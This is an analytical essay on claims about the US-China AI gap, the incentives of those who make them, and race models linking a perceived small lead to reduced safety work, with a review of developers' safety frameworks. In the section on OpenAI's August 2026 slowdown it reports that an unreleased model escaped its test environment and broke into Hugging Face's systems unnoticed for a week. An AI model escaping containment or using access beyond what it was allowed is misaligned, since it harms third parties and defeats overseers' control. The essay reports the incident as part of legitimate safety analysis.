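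Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, points to China's growing manufacturing capacity. The investment bank Jefferies expected the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to be able to process nearly 50,000 wafers (the silicon discs that chips are cut from) a month on its advanced lines in 2025. But AI chips also need fast memory, and processing more of these wafers wouldn't relieve a memory shortage. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million dies (the pieces cut from a wafer, of which one chip may need two) in 2025 but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because memory was short.

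Nvidia's loss of the Chinese market looks like stronger evidence, but good Chinese chips alone can't explain it. In November 2025 Kress said large orders had "never materialized", citing geopolitics and an "increasingly competitive market in China", according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). American rules alone can't explain the missing orders, because the United States had allowed H20 sales again in July. Beijing was also discouraging purchases and had reportedly barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres. McGuire thinks this was a bargaining tactic to get better chips than the H20.

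Later evidence mostly supports McGuire. Somala and Bye's 2026 estimate that Huawei produced about 4% of Nvidia's computing power matches his generous scenario for that year. In the quarter to October 2026, Chinese customers also bought $2.4 billion of Nvidia's Hopper products, which are two generations old. They would have had little reason to buy them if Huawei could supply enough equally good chips. Even Xiang Ligang, a Chinese industry expert who wants China to rely on its own chips, told Global Times that training the largest models still requires advanced hardware. He added that many inference tasks don't, and Huawei may take that business from Nvidia without ever matching its best chips.

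The same calculations make it hard to argue that sales to China are harmless. McGuire estimated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Sales haven't reached that scale. Even at $10,000 per chip, which is surely too low, three million would have brought in $30 billion. That is several times Nvidia's annualized sales to China based on the October quarter.

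### How much of it was true

The best evidence for Huang's claim is the Chinese models. When he said in April 2025 that China was right behind, R1 had been about four months behind o1 at its release. The models that followed over the next 20 months were mostly two to eight months behind, depending on the test. "Right behind us" is a fair description of a few months' lag, though "not behind" was wrong and "nanoseconds" is a joke. China has done better in open-weight models. *Is China about to win the AI race?* (Nolan, 2025) cites an Andreessen Horowitz report that China's open-weight models had overtaken American ones in downloads by November 2025. A year later, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model available.

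Huang also had a point about energy. Nolan notes that China builds power plants and data centres quickly, while Microsoft had AI chips "sitting in inventory" because it couldn't find enough electricity to run them. McGuire, who disagrees with Huang about almost everything else, accepts that China equals or surpasses the United States in electricity generation. But as of late 2026, a lack of power hadn't stopped American companies from expanding. Nvidia's sales had doubled in a year with hardly any contribution from China, and the largest data centre in the world was in Tennessee.

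Huang's figure for researchers is less solid because he has used it in different ways. On the May 2025 call he said half of the world's AI researchers were based in China, but by October he was saying that half came from China (Chon, 2025, *Nvidia's Huang defends China tech talent at DC conference*). Many Chinese researchers work in American laboratories, as Huang has pointed out, and they add to America's strength. The May claim is evidence that China is close, while the October claim mainly supports a more generous visa policy. McGuire does accept that China has at least as much research talent, so Huang's general point may be right even if the number is wrong.

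His prediction that China would win can't be tested without knowing what winning means. Thirteen months later, the best released models were still American.

The strongest parts of Huang's case count against his policy. If China already has the electricity, the researchers and models nearly as good as the best, then the main thing it lacks is advanced chips, which Nvidia wants to sell it. Huang answers that refusing to sell gives Huawei a protected market in which to improve, a view he repeated in December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). That argument could hold even if China were far behind, since a protected market could help a weak competitor as much as a strong one. But it assumes that Chinese companies will stay with Nvidia when they are free to buy from it, and in late 2025 Beijing was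 already steering them to Huawei.

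## Who else gains from a small gap or a large one

Nvidia, which wanted to sell chips to China, and OpenAI, which wanted relief from American state laws, both described China as close behind. On 13 March 2025, OpenAI responded to a White House request for ideas on its planned AI strategy, the AI Action Plan. The company's vice president of global affairs wrote that America was ahead but that DeepSeek had shown "our lead is not wide and is narrowing" (Lehane, 2025).

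### OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk

Lehane asked the government to shield AI developers from state laws, and counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had already introduced that year. He also asked for the freedom to train models on copyrighted material. In both cases he argued that Chinese developers would ignore such rules, so the rules would burden only American ones.

This argument depends on the size of the gap. If state laws delayed American developers by a month, the delay would matter little with a three-year lead but would use up a third of a three-month one. Lehane gave no estimate of the delay, and a count of bills is a poor substitute because most bills never become law.

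He was less impressed by R1 itself, whose reasoning he called "at best on par with several US models". He thought it mattered mainly as a sign of how the competition was going. These claims are consistent, since an unremarkable model can still show that its maker is catching up. But both suited OpenAI, which wanted officials to worry about DeepSeek and customers to stay with ChatGPT. He also proposed that friendly countries protect their data centres by banning Chinese equipment and any Chinese models that created privacy or security risks, which could have removed a free competitor from some of OpenAI's markets.

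Three days later, the Chinese state broadcaster also used the letter. CGTN (2025) reported that Lehane had "acknowledged" that DeepSeek's progress suggested a shrinking American advantage. It presented this as an American admission, though in Washington the same point was an argument for lighter rules.

OpenAI kept linking the lead to things it needed. In October 2025 it told the White House that keeping the lead depended on "chips, data, talent and energy" and asked for more power capacity (OpenAI, 2025). But the company has not taken every advantage available to it from the race. In November 2025 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could "backstop" the debt that AI companies take on to buy chips. Nolan reported that some commentators thought a race with China might justify this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then wrote that the company neither had nor wanted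 such guarantees for its data centres. Friar's suggestion had caused an uproar, which probably made refusing easier.

Dean Ball's remark in July 2026 that Kimi K3 was too good for distillation to explain was a clearer case of a statement against interest, since his employer, OpenAI, had accused Chinese developers of distillation. *新模型爆火，月之暗面首次回应模型蒸馏、暂停新客订阅等质疑* (林, 2026) reported that Ball also criticized K3 as a decelerationist force, because open-weight models reduce what developers can earn from frontier models. That complaint fits OpenAI's interest, and it only makes sense if K3 is nearly as good as the models OpenAI sells.

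Anthropic's case for chip controls, which Dario Amodei made in his January 2025 essay, depended on the US having a lead it could still lose. The controls would be unnecessary if China were hopelessly behind and would look useless if it had already caught up. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from the controls, since they limit its Chinese competitors and may leave more chips for American buyers.

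Amodei's remark that DeepSeek was not much shorter of resources than American AI companies didn't help his case, since it implied that the controls had so far achieved little. Anthropic's accusations of distillation imply that Chinese models owe their scores to Claude, but also that thousands of fraudulent accounts got past Anthropic's defences. When the White House accused Moonshot of copying Fable, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, thanked it and called such distillation industrial espionage, according to Shopifreaks' *White House tech policy chief accuses Moonshot AI* (2026).

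Elon Musk, whose SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, called K3 "impressive". Within days he predicted that Grok 4.5 would beat it, and Moonshot answered "Let's wait and see", according to *China's Moonshot AI Responds to Elon Musk's Grok 4.5 Claim* (Zhang, 2026). Praising a rival carries little risk when you expect to overtake it, and the praise makes overtaking it look like more of an achievement.

### Sacks, Lutnick and Congress

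In June 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said at an Amazon event in Washington that China was perhaps three to six months behind in AI. The White House later clarified that he meant models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind. He was arguing that strict rules on American AI, including export rules, would hand markets to China. In July 2026, after he had left that job, he said "the Kimi Panic needs to stop" as officials considered restrictions on Chinese open models.

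K3 was about three months behind by Raschka's method, at the low end of the range Sacks had estimated a year earlier. So the gap had not grown, but the policy people wanted to base on it had changed. Sacks opposed restrictions both times. His two statements are compatible, since someone who has long believed that China is three months behind has no reason to panic when a new model confirms it. But a consistent opponent of restrictions would also have said both things, whatever he believed about the gap.

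On 30 September 2025, less than four months after Sacks gave his estimate, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the opposite, that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind". He added that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A large gap reflected well on the administration and gave foreign buyers a reason to choose American models. It also made H20 sales to China, which Lutnick had defended in July, easier to justify.

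Sacks described the gap as small when he opposed a restriction, while Lutnick, a member of the same administration, described it as large when he announced a success. They also measured it differently, Sacks in time and Lutnick in test scores.

K3's poor hacking results in July 2026 put Lutnick's department in an odd position. It could present them as American dominance, but it was also investigating how Moonshot had obtained its chips, and a Moonshot that trailed hopelessly would hardly have been worth the trouble. (The chips might of course have been illegal however good the model was.)

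Supporters of stricter controls, in Congress and elsewhere, can cite a large gap as evidence that controls are working or a small one as a reason to tighten them. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, used a small gap to argue for tighter controls when he blamed Nvidia's H20 chip for part of DeepSeek's rise. In doing so, he also conceded that the controls then in force had not stopped a Chinese company from developing a strong model.

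DeepSeek also helped people who wanted more spending rather than restrictions. In testimony to a House committee in 2025, Fist, of the think tank IFP, asked whether DeepSeek was a "Sputnik moment" and recommended policies on research, energy and talent. Nolan reported that Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned about China's dominance in open-source models and urged American companies to invest in frontier teams. Midha's firm makes money by investing in technology start-ups, which gives him a reason to favor more spending.

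### Chinese developers and state media

Moonshot had unusually strong reasons to want to look close to the frontier in 2026. On the day K3 launched, Gordon (2026) reported the company's claim that the model performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5. According to Chinese press reports the following week, Moonshot was preparing to list in Hong Kong and hoped for a valuation of $50 billion in its last private funding round. Lin put its annualised revenue in mid-June at just over $300 million. At more than 160 times revenue, investors would be paying almost entirely for future growth, and having caught up with Anthropic would be a strong reason to expect that growth.

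Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, denied to reporters on 21 July that Moonshot had made K3 by distillation. He credited the company's own inventions, including a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training). Huang said the optimiser got the benefit of 40 trillion tokens of training data from 20 trillion, halving the cost of reaching a given quality (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). Outsiders can't easily check this claim, and a company short of chips would like investors to believe it.

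He was also frank about the chip shortage, saying that Moonshot had prepared for heavy traffic but still underestimated it, and had chosen to give up new revenue to protect its paying users. This admission also flatters the company, because it presents the shortage as a result of high demand.

Moonshot's published test results are better evidence that it will report bad news. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reprinted the company's own comparison from October 2026. On Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific computing, K3.1 Pro scored 38.1, against 63.3 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 68.1 for GPT-6 Astra. On the more general Terminal-Bench 4.0, Moonshot reported 65.7 and placed its model just behind Opus. Artificial Analysis tested it independently and got 67%, which was slightly higher than Moonshot's own figure and the highest score any model had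 reached in its tests.

Moonshot charged a third less per token for K3.1 Pro than for K3, but the new model used 1.6 to 2.4 times as many tokens on the same task, according to *Kimi半年三次道歉* (2026), an article in the magazine China Entrepreneur (中国企业家杂志). At those rates, the same task cost about 7% to 60% more on K3.1 Pro. On 26 October Moonshot apologised for rate limits and unnecessary use of customers' quotas, its third apology in about six months.

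DeepSeek has been the more modest of the two companies, at least in its technical reports, where it has admitted V4's lag and its own shortage of compute. Its engineers may simply be honest, but such admissions can also help the company, because one that trails for lack of chips appears to have better engineers than one that trails despite having plenty.

Chinese state media could report a small gap as a national success. In August 2026, Global Times published *DeepSeek V4 Flash hailed as 'Ferrari at bicycle prices'* (Shen, 2026), which drew largely on enthusiastic posts on X. Several of the people quoted said the model was a hundred times cheaper than its rivals. The article's own figures show a much smaller price difference. V4 Flash scored 50 on Artificial Analysis's index, one point below GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's budget models. It was about four times cheaper than Luna, at $0.28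 per million output tokens against about $1.20.

Shen also quoted Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, who said the race was now about who could put AI to use, rather than who had the most capable model. Developers with less capable models have a reason to prefer this definition. Wang may be right about what matters economically, but that is different from saying that China has caught up. The article also mentions users who still saw a gap with the best models, and a popular saying that Codex (OpenAI's coding tool) and Claude "set the upper limit".

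An October article in China Daily, headlined *China narrowing AI gap with US*, was more balanced. Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, said the gap was two or three years before DeepSeek and had since shrunk to two or three months. But later in the article Yu Xiaohui, the former head of a government research academy, said Chinese models were weaker at demanding reasoning and using tools. He also complained that Chinese AI chips use different software systems, so developers waste time adapting their models to each. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor who co-founded Z.ai, said China still had to catch up in advanced chips and in the basic design of AI systems. Yu's and Tang's comments went against the headline, though researchers who want money for chips and basic research also gain by pointing out what is missing.

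### The paid-promotion allegation

On 24 October 2026, just after Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, an X user named Elshayib alleged that the company was paying foreign influencers to promote Kimi and asking them not to label their posts as paid partnerships. Moonshot had not responded by 30 October, when 中国企业家杂志 published its article. The magazine also quoted an unnamed AI investor who called Moonshot's overseas marketing aggressive and linked it to the company's planned listing.

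The accusation is serious but rests on one user's account. If it is true, some of the excitement about Kimi on X was advertising. Paid posts would not change K3.1 Pro's scores, because Artificial Analysis runs its own tests, but they would matter more for the many readers and reporters who judge a model by what developers say online. Less than three months earlier, Global Times had reported developers' posts about DeepSeek as news, although nothing suggests that anyone paid for those.

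### Why an interested claim can still be true

Everyone in this debate gains from some description of the gap, so dismissing every interested speaker would leave almost nobody to listen to. A more useful test is how likely the speaker would have been to say the same thing if it were false. Suppose OpenAI would call the lead narrow 90% of the time if it were narrow, and 80% of the time if it were wide. Someone who started at even odds should then raise the probability of a narrow lead only to 53% (0.9/1.7). The letter would be weak evidence for a narrow lead. It would be evidence against one only if OpenAI were more likely to call the lead narrow when it was wide.

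Statements against a company's own interest can be much stronger evidence. Suppose Moonshot would publish a 25-point deficit in scientific computing half the time if its model was that weak, and 5% of the time if it wasn't. A reader who began with even odds that the model was that weak would then put the probability at 91% (0.5/0.55). The percentages in both examples are invented, but comparing them shows why a company's bad news about itself deserves more attention than its favorable claims.

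Several of the self-serving claims were also about right. Raschka's estimate of a 130-day gap for R1 is consistent with both Lehane's claim of a narrow lead and Sacks's claim of three to six months. Lutnick's "far behind" was fair for hacking and software engineering.

| Party | Usual claim | Benefit | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The lead is narrow and shrinking | Relief from state laws, freedom to use copyrighted data, more power capacity | Ball said distillation couldn't explain K3 |
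| Anthropic | America leads, and chips protect the lead | Stricter chip controls, fewer strong competitors | Amodei said DeepSeek was not much shorter of resources |
| David Sacks | China is months behind | Fewer restrictions on American AI and its export | He told people not to panic over K3, when the gap was about three months |
| Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department | America dominates | Credit for the administration, sales of American AI | CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on most tests |
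| Supporters of controls in Congress | American chips helped China get close | Stricter chip controls | Moolenaar's remark on the H20 conceded that earlier controls had let a strong model through |
| Moonshot and DeepSeek | Their models rival the best | Customers, investment, Moonshot's share listing | Moonshot published a 25-point deficit to Opus 5.5; DeepSeek put V4 three to six months behind |
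| Chinese state media | The gap has nearly closed | National prestige, demand for Chinese models | China Daily printed Yu's and Tang's lists of weaknesses |

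## Whether believing a rival is close leads developers to cut safety work

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to hold back an extremely capable model until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If a claim that a rival had caught up convinced Anthropic that it had lost this lead, the promise would lapse even if the claim was false. There are theoretical reasons to expect developers to take fewer precautions when they think a rival is close, but it is much harder to show that any developer has done so because of a Chinese model.

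### How a small lead reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

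A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. Enmity runs from 0, when the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Its chance of success would then be just under s − Δ, so that is what overtaking is worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

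(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to win as safely as possible, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1.

To put this in months, suppose that taking every precaution would delay a team by ten months, so a ten-month lead counts as 1. Suppose also that e is 0.8. Both numbers are invented.

| Leader's known lead | Δ | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
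| 8 months | 0.8 | 1 | 0% |
| 6 months | 0.6 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 4 months | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 months | 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% |

Enmity (e) matters as much as the lead. If e were 0.4, a four-month lead would be enough for full safety, and a two-month lead would allow a safety level of 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same e, but the derivation depends only on the follower's, because the leader just has to make overtaking unattractive to the follower. A leader will therefore take too few precautions if it overestimates how badly its rival wants to win or underestimates its own lead.

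### When teams don't know each other's capability

Real developers know less than this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Tests of AI are also imprecise.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability and think a rival's could be anything from 0 to a maximum μ. With two teams, each chooses s = c/(1 + e), up to a limit of 1. Strong teams take more precautions because they expect to win, and a rival's actual progress doesn't affect their choice. If the teams don't even know their own capability, both choose s = μ/(2e), again up to 1.

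The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with e at 0.8:

| What the teams know | Capabilities differ by up to 8 months | Capabilities differ by up to 20 months |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 70% | 27% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 35% |

In both columns, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. The effect of knowing the rival's capability depends on how much teams can differ. When they can differ a lot, this knowledge increases the risk. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety only if it is weak, and weak teams seldom win. A strong team that also knows its rival's capability will cut corners if the rival is strong too.

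In this race the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If k₁ and k₂ are the two scores, the first team wins with probability

exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

where m measures how decisive a small advantage is. A team that is 0.2 ahead wins 55% of the time if m is 1, and 88% of the time if m is 10. Cutting corners buys less when luck matters more, so teams usually do less of it.

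The effect of learning a rival's capability also depends on how much luck matters. Teams compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulations, knowing the rival's capability made the race safer when m was below about 6 and more dangerous above that. Accurate public tests of Chinese models could therefore reduce or increase the danger, depending on the results and on how decisive developers think a small lead is.

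Their main example of a false claim is the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid buildup. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

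The missile example fits parity claims about AI only loosely. American officials thought they were behind, whereas American AI developers have mostly thought they were ahead. The number of missiles also measures speed rather than safety. And the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after officials knew the Soviet claim was false.

### If the leader thinks the gap is smaller than it is

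Armstrong and colleagues assume that any information the teams have is correct, so the effect of a mistaken belief has to be inferred from their model. But Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that overestimating a rival may lead to overinvestment in capability and so increase the risk.

DeepSeek's own tests suggested that V4 Pro was about two months behind the American frontier, while CAISI estimated eight months. Suppose the leader in the example above is eight months ahead but believes its lead is only two. It chooses a safety level of 0.25 instead of 1, which raises the chance of disaster from zero to 75%. The leader gains nothing from this, because the follower would have had no reason to overtake it even if the leader had chosen full safety. The follower could have won only with a safety level below 0.2, so overtaking was worth less to it than the 0.2 it would get from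 letting the leader win.

If the leader makes the opposite mistake and believes it is eight months ahead when it is two months ahead, it takes every precaution. A follower that knows about the mistake can overtake it with a safety level just below 0.8. The leader then loses the race, but the chance of disaster is about 20%, compared with 75% if the leader had known its true lead.

In this model, underestimating its lead is a worse mistake for the leader, by its own values, than overestimating it. Underestimating the lead reduces the leader's expected payoff from 1 to 0.25, a loss of 0.75, while overestimating it reduces the payoff from 0.25 to 0.16, a loss of 0.09. If the model is roughly right, companies that assume every parity claim is true, just to be safe, would be making the worse mistake.

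### Where the model may fail

The model assumes that one team wins and that losing harms the others. This fits the view that the first developer of sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. Its supporters expect AI to speed up AI research so much that even a small lead keeps growing. Other experts expect AI to automate a great deal of work without giving anyone that much power. If they are right, second place may be quite profitable and e may be low. If e is 0.2, a two-month lead would be enough for full safety.

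But having several successful developers isn't necessarily safer, because each can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a version in which the overall risk depends partly on the loser's precautions. In one case, enmity is 0.9, neither side knows its own or its rival's capabilities, and both sides' precautions count equally. Each side's safety level is then 55% of what it would be if only the winner's precautions counted, provided neither version reaches full safety. It falls because each side still bears all the drawbacks of its own precautions but gets less of the benefit.

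The model also assumes that both teams are racing. Rendall and colleagues think that trying to reach superintelligence first risks a race to the bottom on safety, but that China doesn't yet appear bent on such a race. If so, the follower's e is low, and American developers have room for more safety work than they may think.

A distant follower can be more dangerous than a close one. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states deploy risky technologies, a moderately hostile laggard uses the technology only if it catches up, which supports the worry about close races. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in a related model by Stafford and others, a large gap is more dangerous when hostility is high. A laggard that hates losing may gamble because it has little chance of winning safely.

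Safety doesn't always slow development, as a reader objected in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the 2013 paper. An AI system has to be safe in some respects to be useful. A coding assistant that deletes its customers' files, for example, won't keep those customers. This gives developers a commercial reason to prevent everyday failures, but much less reason to prevent rare catastrophes.

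The same reader suggested adding a regulator. Suppose the leader is two months ahead and the law requires a safety level of at least 0.5 from both teams. The follower can't go below 0.5, so the leader can choose almost 0.7 and still win, and the chance of disaster falls from 75% to about 30%. The rule has to bind both teams, or the follower can overtake. Some law of this kind already exists. OpenAI has published a framework explaining how its safety practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

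### What developers' policies say about rivals

In April 2025, less than three months after the Nvidia selloff, OpenAI published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out its policy on severe risks. A model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI may lower these requirements if another developer produces a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards.

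OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The last condition limits the danger, because no developer could undercut another if they all followed it. But OpenAI could still lower its safeguards almost to the level of a careless developer's.

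A parity claim based on general benchmarks shouldn't be enough to trigger the clause, which depends on whether a rival has dangerous capabilities and lacks safeguards. In July 2026, Kimi K3 was near the top on general benchmarks but far behind at hacking. OpenAI's staff would need tests of the dangerous capability itself.

Another part of the framework is looser and doesn't require a public announcement. When OpenAI's safety advisers decide whether its safeguards are sufficient, they also consider the baseline risk from other developers' models, so a rival's careless release could make weaker safeguards look acceptable.

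Anthropic changed its policy more fundamentally in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle, whatever other developers did. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. The research organisation GovAI pointed out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company did not lower any safeguards already in place.

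In the July 2026 version, the promise that depends on Anthropic's lead applies to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. It holds only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. A claim that a rival has caught up could therefore release Anthropic from the promise even if the company only half believed it, because the evidence would no longer be clear. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too. It also says it will match its competitors' precautions if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong argument for safety.

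Anthropic's reasoning resembles the race model, but the company also argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will no longer be able to do useful safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen. The argument is plausible, but it also suits a company that wants to keep selling new models.

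Google DeepMind (2025) made a milder version of the argument on 4 February 2025, eight days after the selloff. It wrote that one developer's security measures are worth much less to society if others don't adopt them, and called for common standards. Despite this concern about other developers, its April 2026 revision introduced a stricter security standard, which *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, considered an improvement.

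OpenAI, Anthropic and Google take rivals into account when they write safety policy. They don't single out Chinese developers in their stated reasons, and their closest competitors were usually one another.

### Shorter tests and earlier releases

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* cites reports from spring 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 22 months before DeepSeek's R1, so most of that period came before DeepSeek became famous. OpenAI was also relying more on automated tests to speed up product development, though it still used human testers, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). Automated tests can be faster without being worse, so shorter reviews don't necessarily mean less safety.

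There is more direct evidence that DeepSeek affected release dates. On 27 January 2025, Sam Altman wrote on X that R1 was impressive and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released its reasoning model o3-mini four days later, but it had already planned to do so around the end of January. Altman's post is good evidence that a Chinese rival made OpenAI want to move faster, but not that OpenAI skipped tests, since a company can also release a model earlier by finishing other work sooner or shortening the wait after testing.

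### OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026

OpenAI slowed work on its unreleased model Astra three weeks after the launch of Kimi K3, which set off the strongest parity claims since R1. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking. It paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and delayed the model's wider release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

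Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI went further on 18 August, pausing frontier training and shifting resources towards safety. It had stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. This training was still paused for its largest model.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for pausing frontier model training: Astra's hacking ability and a security incident. During an internal test, an unreleased model had escaped its restricted environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. 杨's *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* reports that OpenAI's researchers took about a week to notice. Altman said that getting safety right was more important than any company's momentum.

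The pause seems to contradict the race model, but K3's weakness at hacking may help to reconcile the two. The pause concerned hacking, where OpenAI still had a large lead over Moonshot. Its lead over Anthropic was much less secure, so the pause is still some evidence that close competition doesn't always override safety. A serious accident can evidently change a company's priorities, at least for a while.

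财联社's *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, offered a less flattering reading, describing such announcements as the latest fashion in showing off a model's power. A company that says its model is too dangerous to train without new safeguards also implies that the model is very good. That may have made the announcement more attractive to OpenAI, but the company also made real sacrifices.

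OpenAI could absorb both its new monitoring and a two-week pause without losing its lead over Moonshot, but it might fall behind an American rival. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the monitoring would add about 20% in computing costs. According to 财联社, this is 20% of the computing used by the activity being monitored, and it varies widely between tasks. A 60-day job that depended entirely on that computing would take 72 days. The extra 12 days equal about an eighth of K3's 95-day lag, and a two-week pause equals about 15%. By December, OpenAI was describing the pause as a competitive disadvantage and proposing that developers adopt shared rules, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

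The evidence on staffing from the same summer is disputed. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if the report was right, K3's release in the same month is far too little evidence to connect the two events.

None of this evidence can separate the effect of DeepSeek, or of any later Chinese model, from the effect of competition among American developers. Even exact figures for safety staff and spending before and after January 2025 would not be enough, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were competing with one another throughout. Internal records could help if they showed that a developer shortened its planned testing after R1 and gave R1 as the reason. Without such records, outsiders could check whether testing time fell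 more for products that faced a cheap Chinese substitute than for products that didn't.

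## How the idea of a close race entered arguments over AI regulation

In 2025 American politicians often cited China when arguing against rules that would require all AI developers to take precautions. Many of their arguments predated DeepSeek's fame, and some of the best-known speeches hardly relied on Chinese progress.

### Race language before DeepSeek

Scholars were already disputing the idea of an AI arms race in 2019 and 2021. Abiri (2025) cites several of them in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* and says the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the race began in about 2022.

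The idea of a close race did not yet dominate Congress in 2023. OpenAI's Sam Altman openly embraced calls for regulation at a Senate hearing that year, Lima-Strong (2025) recalls in *Transcript*. The language grew more warlike in 2024. In June, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that if AI began to improve itself rapidly, "a lead of mere months could be decisive" (quoted by Amadori and colleagues). In November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most mental tasks at least as well as people. Rendall and colleagues cite this recommendation as an early sign that the race narrative had taken hold.

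An official body was already proposing a crash programme two months before DeepSeek released R1. After the release, speakers could point to a Chinese model, which made the race sound close as well as important.

### Trump's wake-up call and Vance's speech

On the day of the Nvidia selloff, President Trump told House Republicans that DeepSeek's release "should be a wake-up call for our industries". Moments earlier in the speech, according to the official text on the government's document site, govinfo (2025), he mentioned that he had revoked Joe Biden's "destructive artificial intelligence regulations" the previous week, so he had begun to deregulate before the selloff.

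Trump also called DeepSeek's cheaper method "a positive" because American companies could copy it and spend less, though he added that nobody really knew whether the claims were true. He then promised to "unleash our tech companies". He mentioned DeepSeek and deregulation within a minute or two of each other but barely argued that DeepSeek made deregulation necessary.

Vice President J.D. Vance did not mention China or DeepSeek in his speech at an AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He came closest when he said that "some authoritarian regimes have stolen and used AI" for military and surveillance purposes, and when he warned against cheap, subsidised technology from such countries.

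Vance's case against regulation was mostly economic. He said too much of it "could kill a transformative industry", that European privacy law burdened small companies, and that large companies might want safety rules to protect their position. These arguments do not depend on competition from China. Abiri counts the speech as an example of the race narrative, which fits Vance's line that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". But Vance called the United States "the leader in AI" and did not claim that the race was close.

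### The Senate hearing of May 2025

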